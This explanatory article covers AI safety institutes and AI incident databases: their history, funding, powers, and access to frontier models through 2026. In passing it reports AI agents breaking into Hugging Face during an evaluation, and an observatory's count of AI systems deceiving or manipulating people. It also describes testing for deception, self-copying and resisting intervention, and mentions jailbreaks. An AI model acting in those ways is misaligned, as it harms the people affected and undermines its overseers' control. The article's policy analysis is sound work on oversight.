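# AI Safety Institutes and AI Incident Databases: How They Began and What They Do

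## What safety institutes and incident databases are for

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models and research the risks they pose. An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023. The best-known database, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 under the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern together with non-profit groups.

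Staff at an institute want to know what a model can do, ideally before its developer releases it. They work mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful action, such as a filter that screens what users type and what the model returns. In one evaluation in April 2026, the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an attacker in a simulated environment. The researchers could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

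The editors of an incident database want to know what has already gone wrong, so they collect AI incidents, which are events where an AI system played a part in harm to people, property or the environment. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020), the founder of the AI Incident Database, described a social media user who wrote "good morning" and was arrested after automatic translation turned it into "attack them". Each document about an incident is an incident report, and an incident record groups all the reports on one incident under one number. Record 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, held 18 reports in 2020. An event can count even if nothing malfunctioned. Record 1697, the number the database had reached by September 2026, covers a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he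 was seeing.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a self-driving car running a red light at an empty crossing. Organisations disagree on whether near misses count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions and found that the AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, limits the word to harm that has occurred.

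### Why neither kind of evidence is enough

Sidhu and colleagues point out that evaluations cover the failures that testers anticipate, under controlled conditions, while real use reveals others through attacks, unexpected uses and behaviour that appears only once a system is running. Someone testing whether a model would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example, would never have come across the mistranslated greeting.

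Evaluations can also fail to measure what they set out to measure. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government paper that set out the institute's purpose, warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work. A clean result means that the testers, with the time and methods they had, did not get the model to do what they were testing for. This is useful to know, but it is much weaker evidence than a finding that the model cannot do it.

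Incident databases can record a harm only after someone has suffered it or nearly suffered it. They are therefore a poor guard against events too severe to allow even once, which is much of the case for testing beforehand whether models can help with weapons.

An incident can be recorded only if someone notices it. Companies run automated monitors over their systems, but in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. Harm spread thinly over many users may never show up in a company's data. By the summer of 2026, the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK institute, had counted more than 1,600 cases that year in which AI systems showed clear signs of deceiving or manipulating people. It relies largely on what users post on the social network X, and most of those who post are programmers, according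 to *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026), from the Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas. The count therefore probably misses similar cases among other users, such as hospital clerks.

Testers can still use incident records to decide what to test. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes a woman in China whom the authorities shamed for jaywalking after an image recognition system detected her picture on the side of a bus. McGregor wrote that an engineer working on a self-driving car who finds this entry knows to include such images in safety tests.

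Testing an AI model can itself cause an incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents behind the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger duties to share information.

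### How an institute differs from its neighbours

A regulator is a body that makes or enforces binding rules. The EU's AI Office is one, since it oversees the AI market under the EU's AI Act, although it also evaluates models much as an institute would. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no power to make or enforce such rules. According to the UK government's founding paper, its institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. An institute that finds a problem with a model can report it to the developer or to ministers, but cannot itself keep the model off the market.

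Araujo and colleagues think that having no regulatory duties helps an institute stay small and expert, and avoid some of the politics. They also suspect that companies open their models to government testers partly because they fear something stricter if they refuse. If so, the institutes' access depends partly on powers they do not have.

An institute is harder to distinguish from a standards body. Standards bodies write agreed ways of doing something, which organisations often adopt by choice. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An institute's staff also test particular models. The US centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does some of both. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, its tasks as of June 2025 include helping with voluntary industry standards, making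 voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models.

The US AI Safety Institute's work has changed less than its name. After it lost the word "safety" in 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less the same. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), so the term doesn't indicate which models the centre tests.

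A company's own safety team usually knows the model far better than any outsider and works for the firm that decides on release, but others have to take its word. The UK government argued in 2023 that companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality and that outsiders could not verify their evaluation results. It added that only governments can run tests bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

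### Aviation's accident records

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on two older systems, the first of which was aviation's shared record of accidents and incidents. Aviation distinguishes the two by outcome. In McGregor's example, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them while they do so.

American law makes nearly the same distinction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) defines an accident as an occurrence between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Second-degree burns can count as a serious injury. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operations. The operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety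 Board, the federal accident investigator, of any in-flight fire, even if no one was hurt.

The crash that led to the main American system for collecting reports of harmless events shows why such events matter. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no channel for telling other airlines' pilots, as NASA recounts in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

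NASA opened a system for reporting aviation hazards and mistakes in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and does not lead to punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it so that pilots do not report their mistakes to the regulator that could penalise them. An analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter from each report, and staff send alerts to whoever can fix the hazard. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have filed more than 2.3 million reports.

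*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of options for AI governance, treats the separation of airlines, regulators and investigators as essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Reporting can be mandatory and still protect those who report. EU aviation law requires people to report some events and provides for non-punitive treatment of those who do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends following this example for AI.

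It is harder to say how much all this improved safety. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and partly credits the record-keeping. But safety systems and training improved over the same decades, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents its reports prevented. The TWA case is better evidence for the mechanism than the long decline in deaths is.

AI lacks several conditions that helped aviation. McGregor observed that flights take place in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI systems anywhere, so database editors keep encountering kinds of failure that fit no existing category. It is often unclear where an AI incident begins and ends, or whether the same failure in a thousand deployments counts as one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses. In aviation,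 collecting such reports might have saved Flight 514.

### The numbered list of software flaws

McGregor's other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software security flaw a number. Before it existed, makers of security tools counted flaws differently. One tool that claimed to scan for 400 flaws covered about as many distinct problems as another that claimed 200, according to Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009). David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, proposed a common list in January 1999, and it opened that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

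An entry at first held only a number, a short description and a reference to further information. This simple format let two people be sure they meant the same flaw, and others could add severity scores or build tools on top. McGregor copied the design for the AI Incident Database, which gives each incident a number and lets outside groups add their own taxonomies, the fixed sets of categories for sorting incidents.

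Giving away control also helped make CVE work. MITRE assigned virtually all the numbers itself until 2016, and fell behind. The programme then had software makers and other organisations publish entries for the products they knew best. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) credits this change with the programme's later growth. By the end of March 2026 there were 502 of these numbering authorities. Growth has also strained the programme. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports that new entries for 2026 had passed 100,000 by November, compared with 48,171 in all of 2025. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) attributes some of the rise to AI models that find flaws.

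CVE's methods only partly apply to AI. A CVE number identifies a weakness in a particular product, which its maker can usually fix, while an AI incident number identifies something that happened. An AI flaw, a weakness or failure that people can report before it hurts anyone, is closer to what CVE tracks. But Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that a model's output may change with the phrasing or the earlier conversation, which makes a failure hard to reproduce. One flaw can also affect many developers' models, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the person who discovers it must report it to each developer separately.

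*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors have no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities to them, and that vendors seldom accept jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, as vulnerabilities.

There is also a political difference, which may matter most. Governments can collect security flaws with little opposition because most people accept that sharing them benefits both companies and the public. But a company that records harm done by its AI may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says this is why companies and governments have not built the shared network of incident databases he had hoped for, and he advises governments to start with security incidents.

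### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

The dates of the early incident lists come from McGregor, and those of the institutes' founding from Araujo and colleagues.

- Late 2018: Sean McGregor begins the work that becomes the AI Incident Database.
- 2019 to 2020: Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall keep separate lists of AI failures.
- 2020: The AI Incident Database opens with more than 1,000 reports.
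- April 2023: The UK announces a taskforce on advanced models, the forerunner of its institute.
- November 2023: The UK and the US announce their AI safety institutes.
- February 2024: Japan establishes an institute.
- 2024: The OECD publishes its definition of an AI incident.
- February and June 2025: The UK institute, then the US centre, drops "safety" from its name.
- July 2026: OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.
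- October 2026: The White House plans to take in three senior CAISSI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

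## Setting up a national AI safety institute

### From taskforce to institute

AI safety institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The taskforce was to research the safety of advanced AI, but also to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities.

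In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, as Araujo and colleagues recount, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government announced the institute at the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The institute kept the taskforce's safety research, its research team and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce's other duties stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so the people testing models were no longer responsible for promoting them.

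Starting from a taskforce saved the institute a lot of time because it had researchers and money from its first day. Leading AI companies had also promised the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government hoped they would extend this to the institute. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit but started with much less. Almost a year later, Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff there.

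### The British founding paper

The UK government set out its plans for the institute in a paper to Parliament. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This mission is more about knowing of dangers than protecting people from them. The institute would have fulfilled it even if a company released a dangerous model, as long as ministers had known about the danger in advance.

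The paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses. Would a model help someone commit cybercrime, make a biological or chemical weapon, or run a disinformation campaign?
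- Societal impacts, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- System safety and security. Testers would attack whole systems or single safeguards to find out what it takes to break them.
- Loss of control. Testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, make copies of itself or resist attempts to intervene, and possibly for the ability to help build more powerful AI.

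The government expected to do some of the testing for societal impacts after release, using incident reports and data on how people use AI. It also suggested that the institute might help set up a way for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities.

The case for a government institute rested partly on the lack of a common standard in companies' research and on the secret knowledge that national security tests require. The government also argued that it could not regulate a technology it did not understand. Few private organisations were testing the most advanced models in 2023, and most of that testing took place inside the companies that built them. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak said that companies can't "mark their own homework". Companies also did not share information well with each other, because competition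 law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can disclose. A government institute could act as a go-between.

Most of these arguments support testing by outsiders, and a university or non-profit could do much of it. Only the argument about secret knowledge requires the tester to be part of a government. Araujo and colleagues add that being part of the state gives an institute money, authority when it negotiates with companies, and a claim to act in the public interest.

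Under the paper's plan, the institute would not act as a regulator or designate any system as safe. This fits the paper's definition of an evaluation, which is not a pass/fail test. A year later the AI Safety Institute, which had by then tested 16 models, repeated that its results were not "government safety certificates" and that developers were ultimately responsible for the safety of their models. This limit was sensible because a certificate would have implied more than the tests could show, and a company could have pointed to it after something went wrong.

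### Place in government and basis in law

The founders of an institute have to decide how close to ministers it should be. Britain put its institute directly inside a ministry, DSIT, and has since moved it closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI, so the institute still shares a department with officials whose job is to spread the technology.

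The US Department of Commerce (2023) placed its institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), citing NIST's long history of developing standards. The institute's first tasks were to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers. In February 2024, Japan similarly placed its institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, its Digital Trust Centre, which had received its setup funding in 2022.

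Being close to ministers seems to help an institute influence government. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judged that the UK institute had more influence across its government than the US centre had in Washington. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But the two bodies also differ in funding and political circumstances, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in influence comes from their positions within government.

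Britain and the United States both created their institutes without passing a law. British ministers announced theirs, and the Commerce Department set up the American one to support an executive order that President Biden had signed the same week. This was fast, but it also means that later ministers or presidents can rename, move or close the institutes by announcement. Both institutes have since changed their names, and the British one has changed departments.

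Efforts to establish the institutes in law have been slow. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that the government planned to do this for it, and called the plan a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Two years later a House of Commons committee found that the institute's work still depended on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* (2026). In the United States, the House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

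### Money, staff and pay

The UK institute is much better funded than the American one. In 2023 the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute now says it receives £66 million per financial year. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government's multi-year 2025 spending review included £240 million for the institute. The government announced a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

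The US centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* (2026) reported that this was part of $55 million for AI research at NIST, which had a total budget of about $1.8 billion. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

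The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because their centre can draw on the rest of NIST and works with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, while the British institute also gives outside researchers more than £15 million in grants. But these differences probably don't explain a gap of this size, and few people in Washington defend the American figure. The bill in the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

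Hiring is much of the difficulty, because people who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the House committee that the centre should recruit such people for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods in government.

Britain has tried to compete on pay without matching AI companies' salaries. Most of the UK institute's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance. It also offers researchers benefits that are hard to find elsewhere, such as access to models before release and priority use of public supercomputers. By the 2025–26 financial year it had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, and in July 2026 Transformer reported that it had more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

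The American centre has attracted well-known researchers despite its small budget. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, pioneered a method of training models on human feedback, and Transformer described his colleagues as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Funding seems to affect how many models an institute can test, and how thoroughly, more than whether it can attract good people.

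### Powers, and the European alternative

The British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers, but the European Union made its AI Office responsible for both testing and enforcement. The EU launched the office in early 2024 with €46.5 million in setup funding. The office has an AI safety unit and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. Its codes of practice, which set out how developers can meet their obligations, directly inform regulation.

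The AI Office can enforce the law, so it depends less on companies' goodwill than the UK institute or the US centre does. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Developers can legally decline to sign these agreements.

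The argument for separating testing from regulation is that companies may tell a tester more if it cannot punish them. NASA's reporting system for pilots relies on the same idea. The Commons committee accepted this separation in November 2026. It wants a new regulator with legal powers, separate from the institute, which would continue to supply technical evidence.

I would expect a separate regulator to work only if it can require companies to open their models to the institute's testers.

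 Otherwise the institute would depend on goodwill as much as it does now.

### How other countries chose

The table compares these choices. The British and American entries are current, while those for Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU date from 2024 and come from Araujo and colleagues.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Main work | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office | Evaluations, safety research, advice to government | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
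| US | CAISSI, in NIST | Evaluations, guidelines, help with voluntary standards | $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods, standards | Unclear in 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Research | $37 million in setup funding in 2022 |
| Canada | AI safety institute | Evaluations | C$50 million |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Research and innovation, evaluations | Unclear in 2024 |
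| EU | AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million in setup funding |

Japan made the most modest choice, announcing that its institute would do no research and development and planning instead to use other institutes' research and evaluations through partnerships. For a country with few frontier developers, this saves money and avoids repeating work, but it leaves Japan dependent on what the British and Americans are willing to share.

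France gave more weight to innovation from the start, and it renamed the next global summit the AI Action Summit when it hosted the event in February 2025. In India, the debate in 2024 was largely about AI's implications for health, education and farming, although people there also recognised the importance of safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, South Korea, Australia and other countries promised to help build an international network of institutes. By May 2026, Australia and India had formed their own institutes, according to The New York Times.

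### The "first wave" and the charge of narrowness

Araujo and colleagues published their analysis in October 2024, when seven jurisdictions had an institute or something like one. They called the British, American and Japanese bodies the "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI. They worked on research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the centre of each. At the time, only the British institute had published significant work on particular evaluations.

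The paper also suggested that a second wave of institutes, perhaps led by France, might promote innovation alongside safety. Something like this did happen, but the clearest case is the American institute, a member of the first wave, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The 2024 categories are therefore a poor guide to what the institutes do now.

Critics were already calling the first institutes too narrow, for different reasons. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British group that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argued that evaluations covered bias and fairness poorly. They added that testing a model on its own reveals little about its effects wherever people use it. Other critics, mostly American, complained that a focus on safety would hold back innovation and help China.

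The British government has since proved the critics right about bias. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change, which may mean that it had never done much on bias.

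The British institute's work has become broader in other respects. The same announcement created a team to work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and making images of child sexual abuse. The institute also now researches how AI could influence people's views and how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors.

It has also partly answered the complaint about testing models on their own by running what it calls human uplift studies, which test a model and its user together. People such as novices or computer science students attempt steps of a potentially harmful task with an AI model's help, and researchers measure whether the model makes them better at it. But these studies examine misuse, so they would not reveal, for example, that a hospital's software gives worse advice about some patients than others.

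The US centre has moved closer to the position of the critics who worried about competition. NIST describes the centre's national security evaluations as covering only "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also lists several tasks that have little to do with safety as the term was understood in 2023: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, tracking the use of foreign systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In line with these tasks, the centre assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, in 2026.

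The institutes still cover bias and fairness only narrowly, and in Britain this is now official policy. How much harm this does depends on whether anyone else does the work. The founding paper expected the institute to build on the work of other British bodies, including the Ada Lovelace Institute itself. In November 2026, the Commons committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. Most were missing legal powers and duties, such as a right to access models, and the committee did not mention the range of the institute's tests.

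### Do institutes duplicate standards bodies?

Araujo and colleagues reported another criticism, that institutes might repeat the work of organisations such as ISO, the international standards body. Standards bodies already have expertise and established procedures, and two sets of guidelines could make it unclear who is responsible for what. Araujo and colleagues replied that standards bodies are often slow and that some overlap can be useful, since one organisation may catch what another misses.

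Britain largely avoided the problem by leaving formal standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The UK institute has influenced common practice by giving away Inspect, its software platform for building and running evaluations. By November 2024, other governments and some leading developers were using it. DSIT now calls Inspect an international reference point for AI evaluations, though the department is assessing the government's own work. A shared tool can make different teams' tests easier to compare without a committee agreeing on a standard, and no standards body was offering one.

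The risk of overlap is greater in the United States, where the centre is part of a standards agency, NIST. In 2024, NIST already had a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, with plans to evaluate models. The centre's remit now includes working with other NIST staff on guidelines and voluntary standards, which should at least keep them from competing.

Its work in 2026 has been varied. NIST lists an agreement to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy, and has published the centre's recommended practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation. A standards body could have written those practices, though perhaps not so soon after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The centre has also published an assessment of a particular model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, something standards bodies do not normally do.

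So far, little evidence supports the charge that safety institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. Araujo and colleagues raised a related concern that looks more serious. Each institute was running general evaluations of the same few frontier models, so each new one might add less than the last. They suggested that countries specialise. For example, Japan and the Netherlands could use their place in the semiconductor industry to work on the governance of computing power, while Britain and Canada could focus on research.

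## Getting access to models before release

An institute that wants to test a frontier model before release has to get it from the developer. The UK institute and the US centre cannot demand access, so what they can learn from testing depends heavily on what the developer agrees to share.

### What testers need from a developer

Early access lets testers find problems while the developer can still fix them. A researcher at the UK institute told The New York Times that the institute shares its findings with companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Testers who first get a model on release day can still warn people about it, but by then criminals also have access to it.

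Testing a model shortly before release cannot prevent harm from its earlier use inside the company. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the UK institute's leaders warned in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released.

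Testers also need enough time. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published a test in which OpenAI models tried to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Researchers can run several attempts at once, but they then have to study what the model did, repair faults in the test and try again. The institute noted that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. A model that fails during a week of testing may therefore be able to succeed with more time.

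The institute ran that test on versions with the safeguards disabled. A model with working safeguards may refuse to attack a network, which reveals little about whether it could. Attackers may later get past the safeguards, so governments want to know what the model can do without them. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how hard it would be for a member of the public to get the same help.

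Technical information covers what testers cannot learn by using the model. If they know how its safeguards work, they can target the weakest part. Otherwise, two weeks of failed attacks may only mean that they attacked the wrong part. Testers also need a company's own records to answer some questions. The UK institute reported in its November letter that in August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. No outside test could have produced these figures, so the institute has to trust that Anthropic counted properly.

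Finally, the company and the institute have to agree on what stays secret and what the institute can publish. Few companies would share an unreleased model if its details might leak. But if the institute can't publish, the public has to trust the institute instead of the company. British ministers are guarded even about which models their institute has. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which companies cooperate.

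### The British and American agreements

The UK's AI Security Institute gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to The Indian Express. It has also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it says expands their existing collaboration. These agreements have given it access to some of the most capable models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

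The US centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

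The agreements allow joint research and evaluations before and after release. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is a lot for a small body, but the total doesn't measure how long each evaluation took or what the developer changed as a result.

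The public may learn less about this work in future. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, said the centre would probably keep evaluating models internally but might not be able to publish its findings.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second voluntary route on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with other officials.

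They had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure;
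- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

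On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the White House planned to show it only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

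Most of what outsiders know about its contents therefore comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on it, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is a large gap, because testing before release is arguably more important for open models, since a developer can't recall them once people have copies.

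Organisations on both the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics worry the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Having the centres check assessments seems feasible without making the tests public, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

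### How voluntary is the American system?

About ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the decision to national security concerns and a dispute over a possible way around the model's safeguards. According to one member of the House of Lords, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The models became unavailable in the United States too. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the company got permission to restore access only after weeks of negotiations.

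Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Commerce Department had issued the export ban on Anthropic, and KEYT reported that AI companies were confused about who was in charge.

A White House official said that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases. That appears to be legally correct. But a company considering declining a review knows that the same government can cut off its foreign customers within hours, which probably helps the US centre get better cooperation.

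### The autumn 2026 dispute

The UK institute has no comparable threat behind it, and in September it found that another government could interrupt its access.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and announced that only a set of American organisations could use it. This was the first time the UK institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

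The explanation for the lost access comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

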